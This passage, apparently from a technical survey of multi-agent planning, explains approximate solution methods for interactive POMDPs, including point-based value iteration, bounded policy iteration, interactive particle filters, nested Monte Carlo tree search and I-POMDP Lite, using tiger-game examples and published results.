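At the same rate, planning eight steps ahead would require about 13 trillion interactive states. With eight observations, I-PBVI took 177 seconds to plan two steps ahead. For three steps, it ran out of memory after ten hours on a machine with 24 gigabytes.

Hoang and Low's general bound on the number of interactive states also includes i's actions, which would make the factor 72. The measured growth is lower because a level-0 agent treats i's actions as noise, so its belief depends only on its own actions and observations. Following only the actions that j would choose, as the exact I-DID algorithm does, would reduce the factor to about 8, but the growth would still be exponential.

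In Perez Barrenechea's largest test, a drone had to find a target in a 4 × 4 grid while a hostile agent tried to warn the target. The target could be in any of 16 sectors and was either spotted or not, giving 32 physical states. A planner based on particle filtering, the main alternative at the time, ran out of memory when planning more than three steps ahead. I-PBVI planned further, although Perez Barrenechea acknowledges that its maximum horizon was "still not very large" for problems with many states.

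In the smaller tests, level-2 agents earned about the same as level-1 agents when both used the same number of starting beliefs. A deeper model needs more sampled beliefs to do better, so a designer with limited computing time may get better results by sampling more beliefs at level 1 than by adding a level.

Perez Barrenechea identifies two ways I-PBVI loses accuracy. A vector that is best at a sampled belief may be poor at other beliefs, and the planner predicts j's behavior from solutions that are also approximate. He left open what would happen if the starting set of models omitted j's true model.

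Hoang and Low tested this by deliberately leaving out j's true starting belief. When i updates its own belief, the planner drops any probability that moves to an interactive state not on i's list, so the total falls below 1. More can be lost at each step. In their test, none was left after a few steps. Every action then looked equally good, and i began to earn negative rewards.

Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 would keep the agent running but would not correct its predictions. Suppose i's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and its list includes only versions of j who start at 0.5 and therefore listen on the first turn. In fact, j starts at 0.97 and opens the right-hand door. Agent i listens and hears both a growl and a creak from the right. Since every j on its list would have listened, i treats the creak as a false alarm. The new growl then cancels the old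 evidence, and i's belief falls to 0.5. If i had known that j opened the door, it would have discarded the old evidence and arrived at 0.15. If creaks were never false alarms, the creak would reduce the probability of every j on the list to zero, and rescaling would be impossible.

A larger starting set makes such an omission less likely, but the number of interactive states grows in proportion. Hoang and Low included the true starting belief in all their main experiments to avoid disadvantaging I-PBVI. They warn that a planner would rarely have such precise information about a real opponent, especially a human one.

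### Replacing j's beliefs with a controller

*Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* (Sonu and Doshi, 2012) introduces interactive bounded policy iteration (I-BPI), which avoids listing j's beliefs by representing j's policy as a finite-state controller. An interactive state then consists of a physical state and a node of j's controller.

If j follows the five-node controller for a lone tiger player, i needs only 2 × 5 = 10 interactive states, however long the game lasts. Each possible belief of j corresponds to the node that is best for it, so i cannot accidentally leave out j's starting belief. The saving grows with deeper nesting, because the count falls from order Mˡ to order Nˡ, where N is now the number of nodes. At level 3, replacing 100 models with five nodes reduces the count from 1,000,000 to 125.

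I-BPI starts with a one-node controller at every level, each with a randomly chosen action. One full backup expands each controller to at most one node per action. In the tiger game, the actions are listening, opening the left door and opening the right door. I-BPI then alternates between evaluating and improving the controllers.

Evaluation finds the value V(s, nⱼ, nᵢ) of being in physical state s when j is at node nⱼ and i is at node nᵢ. It solves one linear equation for each combination:

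V(s, nⱼ, nᵢ) = Σ Pr(aᵢ | nᵢ) Pr(aⱼ | nⱼ) [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ Tᵢ(s, a, s′) Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) Pr(n′ⱼ | nⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ) Pr(n′ᵢ | nᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ) V(s′, n′ⱼ, n′ᵢ) ]

The outer sum runs over both agents' actions, and the inner sum over the next physical state, both observations and both next nodes. The structure resembles that of the belief update, except that j moves from node nⱼ to n′ⱼ instead of changing its belief. A problem with 99 physical states and 12 nodes in each controller has 99 × 12 × 12 = 14,256 equations.

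The improvement step replaces nodes with better ones where possible, without increasing the number of nodes. For each node, the planner solves a linear program to find a mixture of actions and next nodes that is worth more than the old node in every interactive state. The program maximizes the smallest gain, ε. Suppose the old node is worth (0, 0) in two states, and two replacements are worth (5, −2) and (−2, 5). Neither is better in both states, but choosing between them with equal probability is worth (1.5, 1.5), so the planner can replace the node with this mixture and gain ε = 1.5. This step adapts a method that Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier published for POMDPs in 2003.

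The planner works upwards from level 0, improving each controller once before returning to the bottom. Finishing j's controller before starting on i's would leave it without a useful plan for i if it had to stop early. But alternating means the planner must evaluate i's controller again after each change to j's, because the change alters i's planning problem. In Sonu and Doshi's experiments, i's controller settled only after j's had.

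They compared I-BPI with published results for I-PBVI on the tiger game and on machine maintenance, a cooperative problem with three physical states in which two agents look after a machine:

| Problem | Level | I-BPI: average reward | I-BPI: time (s) | I-PBVI: average reward | I-PBVI: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 11.34 | 69 | 5.34 | 2,000 |
| Tiger | 2 | 12.48 | 1,109 | 3.15 | 696 |
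| Tiger | 3 | 13.00 | 3,533 | none | none |
| Tiger | 4 | 13.22 | 3,232 | none | none |
| Machine maintenance | 1 | 20.22 | 15 | 4.86 | 815 |
| Machine maintenance | 2 | 20.55 | 39 | 3.27 | 431 |
| Machine maintenance | 3 | 21.28 | 117 | none | none |
| Machine maintenance | 4 | 21.36 | 157 | none | none |

I-BPI earned much higher rewards than I-PBVI, and it was the first method to go beyond two levels. The running times are less comparable because the I-PBVI figures come from earlier work. In the tiger game at level 2, I-BPI took longer but earned about four times as much reward. Each added level helped less than the one before. Reward in the tiger game rose by 1.88 points between levels 1 and 4, with 1.14 of that coming from the step to level 2 and 0.22 from the step to level 4.

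Sonu and Doshi also solved two larger problems at level 1. In one, a drone chases a fugitive on a 5 × 5 grid. The drone's model has 81 physical states, and solving the problem took about two hours and 13 minutes. In the other, which has 99 physical states, investigators with nine actions and 11 observations try to catch money launderers. I-BPI solved it in 23 minutes with a controller of 12 nodes. An earlier particle-filtering solution had taken more than ten times as long and applied only to a given starting belief. At level 2, solving either problem took well over Sonu and Doshi's two-hour limit. A later version of I-BPI handled up to five agents.

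I-BPI's main weakness is that it can get stuck at a local optimum. A new node must be better in every interactive state, so the planner rejects a change that helps a lot in likely states but does slight harm in an unlikely one. To escape, the planner can add a node suited to a belief that i might reach from the point where the planner is stuck. In the tiger game, average rewards generally rose as the planner added these nodes, but the method does not guarantee the best policy, and Sonu and Doshi describe the quality of the final controller as unpredictable.

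The same weakness affects the model of j. If j's controller is stuck or has too few nodes, i will plan against a less capable opponent than the rational one the controller is supposed to represent. A small controller also prescribes the same behavior for beliefs under which a rational player would act differently, and i cannot detect this mistake using its own model.

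## Sampling nested beliefs: particle filters and tree search

Point-based methods and controllers fix a set of beliefs or policies for the other agent, j, before planning starts. A planner can instead sample models of j from the belief of the subject agent, i, which concentrates computation on the models that i considers likely.

The standard tool for this is the particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of sampled states called particles. In the tiger game, if 85 of 100 particles have the tiger on the left, they represent a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is there. After each step, the filter moves every particle to a next state drawn from the transition function and weights it by the probability of the actual observation in that state. It then draws the same number of particles from this set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. If a lone player starts with 50 particles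 on each side and hears a growl from the left, each left particle gets a weight of 0.85 and each right particle 0.15, so about 85 of the 100 new particles have the tiger on the left.

### The interactive particle filter

In 2009, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz extended this method to nested beliefs. In their interactive particle filter, each particle holds a physical state and a model of j. At level 1, the model includes j's belief as an ordinary list of probabilities. At level 2, j's belief is itself a set of particles, each with a physical state and a model of i. To update i's belief, the filter takes each particle through these steps:

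1. Solve j's decision problem for the model in the particle, and draw one of j's optimal actions.
2. Draw the next physical state, given both agents' actions.
3. Make one copy of the particle for every observation j might have received, and update j's belief in each copy. If j's belief is a set of particles, run the filter on that set, one level down.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of j's observation times the probability of what i actually observed.

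When all the particles have gone through these steps, the filter draws N of the weighted copies to form the new belief.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz apply this method to the first round of listening described earlier, using two particles, one for each position of the tiger, both with j at 0.5. Each particle splits in two because j may have heard a growl from either side. The copy with the tiger on the left and j at 0.85 gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.765 = 0.65. The other three get 0.115, 0.020 and 0.115. These weights, divided by their total, match the exact update.

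The error arises when the filter cuts the four copies back to two. There is a 72% chance that both remaining copies have the tiger on the left, which would make i certain that the tiger is there when it should believe so with probability 0.85. With 1,000 particles, the typical error from this draw is only about 0.01.

In step 3, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prefer to try every observation for j. Drawing a single observation would take less work, but a small sample would then often miss the beliefs that j reaches after unlikely observations.

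### Cost and accuracy

With N particles at each level, the planner has to solve on the order of Nˡ models at level l. The formula is the same as for M candidate models, but the designer can choose N, whereas j may have infinitely many possible models. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles at deeper levels, arguing that deeply nested beliefs are less likely to affect the best policy.

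They compared the filter with a method that calculates the belief at the points of a regular grid. These are the times for one belief update in the two-player tiger game:

| | 500 particles or grid points | 1,000 particles or grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, particle filter | 0.15 s | 0.33 s |
| Level 1, grid | 22 s | 85 s |
| Level 2, particle filter | 143 s | 701 s |
| Level 2, grid | 2,080 s | 4,623 s |

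Doubling the number of particles multiplied the filter's running time by 2.2 at level 1 and by 4.9 at level 2, roughly consistent with growth proportional to Nˡ. Sampling accounts for only part of the filter's advantage over the grid method, because the grid method solved j's models exactly while the filter solved them approximately. The filter also needed considerably more particles at level 2 than at level 1 to reach the same accuracy.

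For level 1, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz bound the error using a standard result about averages of random samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated value of a plan is within

ε = (αmax − αmin) · √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of its true value, where αmax and αmin are the plan's highest and lowest values in any interactive state. For opening a door on the last turn of the tiger game, these values are 10 and −100, so 1,000 particles and δ = 0.1 give an ε of 4.3. Halving it takes four times as many particles.

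The bound grows with the horizon because each step adds its own error. In practice, the losses were much smaller:

| Tiger game | Worst observed loss | Error bound | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 100 particles | 5.6 | 64.7 | 209 |
| 2 steps, 1,000 particles | 0 | 41.5 | 209 |
| 3 steps, 100 particles | 4.4 | 120.9 | 298 |
| 3 steps, 1,000 particles | 2.8 | 77.6 | 298 |

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found no useful bound for deeper nesting. At level 2, j's belief is also a sample, and even a small error in it can make i predict the wrong action. They also could not guarantee that value iteration converges over an infinite horizon, because the random filter can return different beliefs for the same input.

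Sampling eases the curse of dimensionality because the planner stores N particles instead of a probability for every interactive state. As N grows, the error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the size of the state space, but a larger space needs more particles to reach a given error. With few particles, the sampled beliefs were further from the exact ones in a drone reconnaissance problem with 36 physical states than in the tiger game.

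### The look-ahead tree

The filter does not reduce the curse of history, because i must still consider each of its own actions and observations at every future step to choose an action. In the tiger game, i has three actions and six observations, so each belief leads to 18 others, and the fifth step has 18⁴ = 104,976 beliefs. Machine maintenance has three physical states instead of two, but each belief leads to only eight others. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's planner solved machine maintenance for five steps in 18 minutes but ran out of memory at five steps in the tiger game.

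Their remedy is to sample i's observations as well. At each belief in the tree, the planner draws a few observations according to their probabilities and ignores the rest. If i is at 0.5 and certain that j will listen, eight draws after listening give on average only 2.7 different observations out of six, because the two without a creak make up 90% of the probability. The planning times for the tiger game at level 1 show the saving:

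| Steps | Grid | Particle filter | Particle filter with sampled observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 s | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 | 11 min 22 s | 1 min 44 s | 15 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 19 min 17 s | 2 min 53 s |
| 5 | out of memory | out of memory | 4 min 13 s |
| 7 | out of memory | out of memory | 11 min 52 s |

The tree still grows exponentially, but more slowly. The drone problem has only three observations, so the planner usually sampled most of them and saved little time when planning two or three steps ahead. Sampling did make a four-step plan possible, but computing it took two hours.

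Average rewards came close to the optimum with only a few distinct observations. But sampling can miss a rare observation that should change the plan, such as a creak in the tiger game. If i thinks j has a 0.09 chance of opening a door, eight sampled observations will include no creak about one time in five.

### Treating the other agent as noise until it matters

This kind of planner works online, meaning it plans from its current belief, acts, updates the belief and plans again. It does no planning for beliefs that never arise, but it has to finish each round of planning before the next move. In *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, Sonu and Doshi reduce the computation by ignoring j's beliefs for the first few moves.

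The method is for problems where i never observes j's actions directly and can only infer them from changes in the physical state. For example, in a tiger game without creaks, i might think there is a 0.2 chance that j has just opened a door and moved the tiger to a random side. If i's belief in "left" was 0.97 and it now hears a growl from the right, the chance that j opened a door rises to 0.42. If i's belief was 0.5, i learns nothing about j from the growl. Agent i may therefore do better to locate the tiger first and think about j later.

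In the first phase, i treats j as noise and uses a fast POMDP solver. At each step it also bounds the value of its belief from below by the value of the POMDP it is solving, and from above by the value i could expect if it saw the physical state but remained unsure about j. The bounds usually move closer together as i becomes surer of the state. When the gap falls below a fraction ε of the largest possible difference in total reward, i switches to the interactive particle filter.

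Sonu (2015) tested this in a tiger game without creaks, in which the tiger stayed behind the same door three quarters of the time after an agent opened a door. The useful range of ε was narrow, since i switched on the first step at 0.1 and never switched below 0.075. At the smallest value that caused a switch, the method took about half as long as running the particle filter throughout but earned significantly less reward.

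The bounds allow large errors, although Sonu describes them as tight. Over five steps without discounting, total rewards in the tiger game can differ by up to 550. At ε = 0.075, the bounds may therefore be 41 points apart when i switches, although no five-step plan can earn more than 50. Agent i also enters the second phase with its original beliefs about j, even though j has been listening and may now be ready to open a door.

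### Monte Carlo tree search

The planners described so far expand every action at every belief they reach. Monte Carlo tree search instead runs many simulations and tries promising actions more often. David Silver and Joel Veness adapted it to POMDPs in 2010 as partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which needs only a simulator of the problem and a set of particles for the current belief.

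Each simulated game starts from one of the particles. Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues (2025), in *POSGGym*, divide what follows into three stages. While the game is still inside the tree built so far, the planner selects the action with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · √( ln n / nₐ )

Here Q(a) is the average reward that followed action a in earlier simulations, n is the number of visits to this node of the tree, nₐ is the number of times the planner chose a there, and c is a constant. When a simulation leaves the tree, the planner adds a new node and estimates its value, often by continuing with random actions. It then uses the result to update the averages at all the nodes the simulation passed through.

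The second term of the score keeps the search from abandoning an action too early. Suppose that after 100 simulations, 80 that began with listening have averaged 2, and ten that began with opening the left-hand door have averaged −45. With c = 110, listening scores 28 and opening the door scores 30, so the planner simulates opening the door again. After the planner takes a real action and receives an observation, it continues from the matching node in the tree.

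In an I-POMDP, each simulated game needs a model of j as well as a physical state. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, the trust-task study described earlier, used POMCP this way. Its method still had to calculate some beliefs explicitly, because a simulated partner must be able to learn during the game.

### One tree for each level

In *Online Planning for Interactive-POMDPs using Nested Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Schwartz, Zhou and Kurniawati (2022) build a search tree for the other agent too. Their planner, I-NTMCP (interactive nested tree Monte Carlo planning), keeps one tree per level of reasoning. For a level-2 agent i, these would be a tree for i at level 2, one for j at level 1 and one for i at level 0.

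Each node in j's tree corresponds to a history of j's actions and observations. To choose j's action in a simulated game in i's tree, the planner looks up j's simulated history in j's tree and uses the policy the search has found at that node. It chooses i's actions for games in j's tree the same way, using the level-0 tree, which treats j as noise.

Each level therefore adds one tree, whereas in the interactive particle filter each level multiplies the number of models by N. The planner also concentrates on the histories j is likely to have, given i's current belief, instead of solving j's problem for every situation. But the trees share a limited number of simulations, and if j's tree is searched poorly, i's predictions of j will be poor.

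The published code, *i-ntmcp*, contains two test problems, Pursuit-Evasion and Runner-Chaser, the latter on grids of several sizes. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems*, Schwartz (2023) reports that I-NTMCP found substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite, up to 50 times faster. It also planned effectively at much deeper levels than earlier methods and in a problem with more than 88,000 states, whereas the largest problem Sonu and Doshi solved with controllers had 99 physical states.

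I-NTMCP assumes i knows j's level, which Schwartz acknowledges is a strong assumption. Researchers are still developing the general approach. *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns level-k reasoning into a planner for agents that must coordinate without central control.

### Planning against a fixed set of policies

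A planner can avoid nested reasoning by assuming that j follows one of a few ready-made policies. Researchers who use this approach call each policy a "type", although it is closer to a subintentional model than to an I-POMDP type. Agent i keeps a joint belief over the physical state, j's policy and j's history. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a driver who may be aggressive or cautious. If aggressive drivers fail to slow down at a junction 80% of the time and cautious ones 10%, seeing a driver fail to slow down raises the probability that the driver is aggressive from 0.5 to 0.89.

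The planner can then predict j's next action by looking it up in a policy instead of solving a decision problem. But the joint belief still grows exponentially with the horizon and the number of agents, as *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) points out. The paper introduces a planner, POTMMCP, that also uses the known policies to guide its search. A "meta-policy" selects which policy to use as the guide. The search at first favors the actions recommended by that policy, but less so as simulations accumulate.

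*Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz and Kurniawati, 2023) tests a forerunner of POTMMCP on problems with up to 10¹⁴ states and 10⁸ observations. In his thesis, *Towards Scalable Planning in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Environments*, Schwartz proves that POTMMCP converges to the optimal solution if its models of the other agents are accurate.

In their 2025 experiments, Schwartz and colleagues tested how well the planner performs when its models of the other agent are wrong. For each of several games with one other agent, they prepared 10 to 12 policies and divided them into two groups. The planner knew one group and met partners from either group. It had between 0.1 and 20 seconds to search before each move. They also compared it with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning against the known group, whose training took up to 48 hours on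 32 processors and a graphics card.

Against partners from the known group, POTMMCP with 20 seconds per move matched the network's average performance. In a driving game it crashed in 0.12% of episodes, compared with 4.14% for the network, probably because it could replan in situations that were rare in the network's training. Against unfamiliar partners, the network did better than all the planners on average. Longer searches sometimes lowered the planners' rewards, because the planners were optimizing against the wrong model of the partner.

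I-NTMCP, set to level 2, generally did worse than the planners that used known policies, even though those policies were wrong for the partners in this test. Schwartz and colleagues give two reasons: the partners did not use nested reasoning, and I-NTMCP had to divide its simulations among several trees. The result is a reason not to assume nested reasoning by default, but it does not show how I-NTMCP would compare with the other planners when partners do reason about i.

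Accurate models of the partner were not always enough either. In a foraging game, the planners had at most 2,320 particles to represent about five million possible starting states. Many features of the state never changed during an episode, so if no particle started with the right value for one of these features, later observations could not supply it. The planner that combined search with the trained network never gave the true state a probability above 0.04, and its rewards fell as it searched longer.

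## I-POMDP Lite: assuming the other agent sees the true state

The sampling methods either keep a belief for the other agent, j, in every particle or replace j with a ready-made policy. I-POMDP Lite instead works out j's policy from j's rewards, as an I-POMDP does, but assumes that j sees the true physical state. Agent j then has no belief to track, and its policy is a table with the probability of each action in each state. Hoang and Low, who published the method as *Interactive POMDP Lite*, compute this table before play starts. The subject agent, i, still has only noisy observations, so its planning problem remains a POMDP.

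### Nested MDPs

The table comes from a nested MDP, a recursive model of agents who all see the state. Hoang and Low based this model on cognitive hierarchy theory. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) proposed the theory because players in many experiments do not reach an equilibrium. A step-0 player chooses at random. A step-k player responds optimally to a mixture of players at steps 0 to k − 1, so every player above step 0 believes that nobody else thinks as far ahead as they do.

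A nested MDP applies the same idea to a game whose state changes. Its numbering starts one step later, because a level-0 agent already responds optimally to a random opponent. Write π̂ⱼᵏ(s, aⱼ) for the probability that a level-k agent i gives to j taking action aⱼ in state s. Then

π̂ⱼ⁰(s, aⱼ) = 1/|Aⱼ|

π̂ⱼᵏ(s, aⱼ) = p(0) πⱼ⁰(s, aⱼ) + … + p(k−1) πⱼᵏ⁻¹(s, aⱼ) for k > 0

Here p(l) is the weight i gives to j being at level l. Hoang and Low make the weights equal if i has no better information. A level-l agent j follows the policy πⱼˡ, choosing with equal probability among its optimal actions in each state.

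Given this prediction, i finds its own best action by dynamic programming. If Uₙ(s) is the value of state s with n steps left, then

Uₙ₊₁(s) = max over aᵢ of Σ π̂ⱼᵏ(s, aⱼ) [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Uₙ(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over j's actions and the inner sum over the next states. Swapping i and j in the equation gives j's policy at each lower level.

Nested MDPs differ from the original theory of Camerer and colleagues in their numbering and their treatment of random players. A step-2 player in the original theory allows for some opponents who play at random, but the corresponding nested-MDP agent, at level 1, is certain that its opponent is at level 0. Agents at higher levels also leave random players out of their mixture of opponents.

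### A two-state example

Suppose a pursuer, i, and an evader, j, each occupy one of two rooms. The state is "together" or "apart". On each turn, both players simultaneously stay or move to the other room. The pursuer gets a reward of 1 if they end the turn together, the evader gets 1 if they end it apart, and moving reduces the mover's reward by 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9.

A level-0 player thinks its opponent moves half the time, so whatever it does, it expects the two players to be equally likely to end the turn together or apart. Staying is worth 0.5 and moving is worth 0.3, so both level-0 players always stay.

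The level-1 pursuer predicts that the evader will stay. With one turn left, staying earns 1 if the players are together, and moving earns 0.8 if they are apart. With two turns left and the players apart, moving is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7, while staying is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The pursuer therefore moves when they are apart and stays when they are together. The level-1 evader does the reverse.

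The level-2 pursuer considers a level-0 and a level-1 evader equally likely. If the players are apart, both kinds of evader stay, so the pursuer moves. If they are together, the level-0 evader stays and the level-1 evader moves, so the pursuer assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the evader's actions. With two turns left, staying is worth 1.085 and moving is worth 0.885, so the pursuer stays.

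That last choice depends on the weights. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a similar hierarchy in which the weights follow a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 2, this distribution would make a level-1 evader twice as likely as a level-0 one, so the level-2 pursuer would move to follow the level-1 evader.

Equal weights become less realistic as k increases. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a cognitive hierarchy in which step 1 is the most common and 90% of players are at steps 0 to 3. A level-10 nested-MDP agent with equal weights would expect 70% of its opponents to reason beyond step 3.

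The assumption of random play at the bottom also matters because the level-0 model shapes the behavior of every higher level, as *ElementaryNet* (2025), a paper on predicting human choices in games, points out. Suppose level-0 players in the two-room game expected their opponents to move every turn. When the players were apart, a level-0 evader would expect the pursuer to enter its room, so it would move to the room the pursuer is in now. A level-1 pursuer would then stay put in both states instead of moving when they are apart. *ElementaryNet* also cites a 2019 finding by James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown that replacing random play with simple heuristics can improve predictions.

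Solving the level-2 pursuer's problem required solving four MDPs, at levels 0 and 1 for the evader and levels 0 and 2 for the pursuer. In general, level k requires 2k MDPs, because each agent has a single policy at each level and every higher level reuses it. With a fixed number of actions, one backup takes time proportional to |S|². The total time for h steps is O(kh|S|²), which grows linearly with the depth of reasoning k.

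### The I-POMDP Lite planner

I-POMDP Lite combines this prediction with a POMDP for agent i:

⟨S, Aᵢ, Aⱼ, Ωᵢ, T, Oᵢ, Rᵢ, π̂ⱼᵏ, γ, b₀⟩

The last element, b₀, is i's initial belief over the physical states. Agent i is also uncertain about what j will do, so it needs a joint distribution over states and j's actions. Hoang and Low factor this distribution into two parts:

b(s, aⱼ) = b(s) · π̂ⱼᵏ(s, aⱼ)

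The second factor never changes, so the planner stores it once and updates only b(s). For 1,000 sampled beliefs, 100 states and three actions, the planner stores 100,300 numbers instead of 300,000. The factoring relies on j seeing the state. If j's action depended on what j had heard, i would need a separate prediction for every belief j might hold.

The value of a belief is

V(b) = max over aᵢ of [ Σ b(s) π̂ⱼᵏ(s, aⱼ) Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(aⱼ, oᵢ | b, aᵢ) V(b′) ]

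where the first sum runs over states and j's actions, and the second over j's actions and i's observations. The new belief is

b′(s′) = β Oᵢ(s′, aᵢ, oᵢ) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) π̂ⱼᵏ(s, aⱼ) b(s)

In the full I-POMDP, the update also includes j's possible observations and the term τ for j's change of belief. I-POMDP Lite leaves both out, so i's belief is the same size as in an ordinary POMDP. In Hoang and Low's ten-state test game, i's belief has ten entries however far ahead i plans.

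The value function is still piecewise linear and convex, so Hoang and Low solve the problem with point-based value iteration. A backup works as it does for a POMDP, except that it projects each stored alpha vector back one step for each combination of j's action and i's observation, not just for each observation.

Hoang and Low put the cost of one backup at O(|Aᵢ||Aⱼ||Ωᵢ||B|²|S|), where B is the set of sampled beliefs. Treating the numbers of actions and observations as constants, and adding the cost of the nested MDPs, they get a total of

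O(h|S|(k|S| + |B|²)).

This leaves out projecting the vectors, which adds a term of order |S|²|B| to each backup if every state can lead to every other. That term matters when there are more states than sampled beliefs. The total is polynomial either way, and it grows linearly with both the horizon and the level.

### Whether agent i sees what j did

The 2013 belief update does not sum over j's actions. It gives the new belief for one particular aⱼ, and the value equation considers each aⱼ separately. Taken literally, these equations mean that i learns j's action after every turn.

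If i does not see j's actions, the planner will overestimate how well i can do, because its plans depend on information i will not have. Such plans also take more computation to find. In a tiger game with two possible growls and no creaks, an exact backup from three vectors produces 3 × 3⁶ = 2,187 candidate vectors if the plan depends on j's action, and 27 if it does not.

If i does see them, each action is strong evidence about the state, because i believes j knows the state. Suppose one of the two rescuers described earlier, whose private signals are 80% accurate, can watch its partner choose a door first. The partner chooses the left door, but the rescuer's own signal points right. If the partner was only following its own signal, the two signals cancel and the victim is equally likely to be behind either door. A rescuer using I-POMDP Lite would instead be certain that the victim is on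 the left, because it assumes its partner can see the victim and would choose the correct door.

Zhang and Doshi (2022), in *sIPOMDPLite-Net*, use a version that suits an agent who cannot see j's actions. They sum over those actions:

b′(s′) = β Oᵢ(s′, aᵢ, oᵢ) Σ T(s, a, s′) π̂ⱼ(s, aⱼ) b(s)

where the sum now runs over both s and aⱼ. The neural network that they build on this model receives j's action as an input instead.

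Eck, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, state that i need not observe the others' actions and can infer them from changes in the environment. Their printed belief update still depends on those actions and omits their predicted probabilities. However, their planner samples the others' actions and builds a search tree that branches only on i's own actions and observations, which has the same effect as summing over the others' actions. They also let i's observations depend on everyone's actions, so i could hear a door creak when another agent opens it. Hoang and Low's definition rules this out because i's observations depend only on the new state and i's own action.

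The versions also number their levels differently, so results for "level 2" in different papers may not be comparable. Hoang and Low (2012), in *Intention-Aware Planning under Uncertainty for Interacting with Self-Interested, Boundedly Rational Agents*, presented an earlier form, IA-POMDP. With k = 2, it predicts j's actions from an equal mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2. The 2013 version uses only levels 0 and 1. Zhang and Doshi number the levels from j's side and include j's top level in the mixture. For Eck and colleagues, a level-1 agent assumes that the others act at random, and a higher-level agent assumes that they are all exactly one level below it. Their level-2 agent therefore expects the others to respond optimally to random play, which is how a level-0 agent behaves in Hoang and Low's numbering.

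### How Lite differs from the full I-POMDP

| | Full I-POMDP | I-POMDP Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent j's frame | Can be uncertain, with several candidates | Known in advance |
| Agent j's belief | Hidden, and i keeps a distribution over it | None, because j sees the state |
| Learning about j during play | Agent i revises the probability of each model | None, because the prediction is fixed before play |
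| Nesting | Beliefs about beliefs, with up to order Mˡ POMDPs | Policies that respond to policies, with 2k MDPs |

To solve j's MDPs, the planner needs to know j's frame, including its rewards. If i is unsure whether j is a friend or a rival, I-POMDP Lite cannot represent this uncertainty, and i cannot resolve it by watching j.

Hoang and Low acknowledged in 2012 that I-POMDP Lite is less expressive than an I-POMDP, but considered its assumption practical when j's sensors are better than i's. They also recommended it when i does not know how well j can see and does not want to underestimate j, especially in competition. In 2013 they added that an agent with accurate sensors and predictable actions behaves much like one that sees the state, and they derived an error bound to support this.

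They also argue that people rarely reason about each other's beliefs in the way an I-POMDP does, and suggest that people instead consider what the other person would do in a few specific situations and how likely each situation is. This describes some everyday decisions well. But someone who tells a colleague that a meeting has moved does so because they believe the colleague doesn't know, and Lite cannot represent that.

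### The tiger game with a sighted opponent

The two-player tiger game shows how this assumption can go wrong. An agent j who sees the tiger can earn 10 every turn by opening the other door. Agent i's actions don't affect j's rewards, so this is j's best policy whatever i does. Lite therefore predicts, at every level and for any weights, that j will open the safe door every turn.

Agent i expects the other agent to open a door on every turn, which moves the tiger. If i starts at 0.5 and hears a growl from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. Before the next growl, i expects the tiger to have moved again, so its belief returns to 0.5. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85 again, instead of the 0.97 it would reach if i expected the tiger to stay put. At 0.85, opening the right-hand door is worth 110 × 0.85 − 100 = −6.5 and listening is worth −1, so i never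 opens a door, however long the game lasts.

Now suppose j cannot see the tiger and is in fact listening. The tiger then stays put, and two matching growls justify a belief of 0.97. Opening the opposite door is worth about 6.7, but i goes on listening.

A player who correctly assumes that j only listens can follow the lone player's rule and wait for a lead of two growls. Two growls agree with probability 0.745, so it listens for about 2.7 turns on average before opening a door. Its average reward is (6.7 − 2.7)/3.7, or about 1.1 per turn. If j really does see the tiger, the same player does badly. Successive growls are then unrelated and agree only half the time, so the player listens for four turns on average and then loses 6.5 by opening a door. These are the average rewards per turn if the player ignores creaks:

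| | Agent j only listens | Agent j sees the tiger and opens a door every turn |
|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP Lite | −1 | −1 |
| Player who assumes that j only listens | 1.1 | −2.1 |

Lite avoids the worst result, which supports Hoang and Low's advice not to underestimate a rival. But i loses about 2.1 points per turn by overestimating j, more than the 1.1 that the other player loses by underestimating j.

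An I-POMDP agent can consider both assumptions at once, with a j that sees the true state as one candidate model and a j with 85% accurate hearing as another. Suppose the agent considers them equally likely, and the j with imperfect hearing starts at 0.5 and therefore listens first. Creaks then help the agent tell the two apart, as they did for the players with different penalties. The probability that j sees the true state falls to about 0.05 after a turn without a creak and rises to about 0.90 after a turn with one. Including a j that sees the true state adds little to the problem, because its belief always matches the physical state.

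Lite cannot learn this way. Agent i is 18 times as likely to hear no creak when j listens as when j opens a door, so ten turns in a row without a creak favor listening by more than three trillion to one. Lite still predicts that j will open a door on the eleventh turn. If both players use Lite, each expects the other to open a door every turn, and both listen forever.

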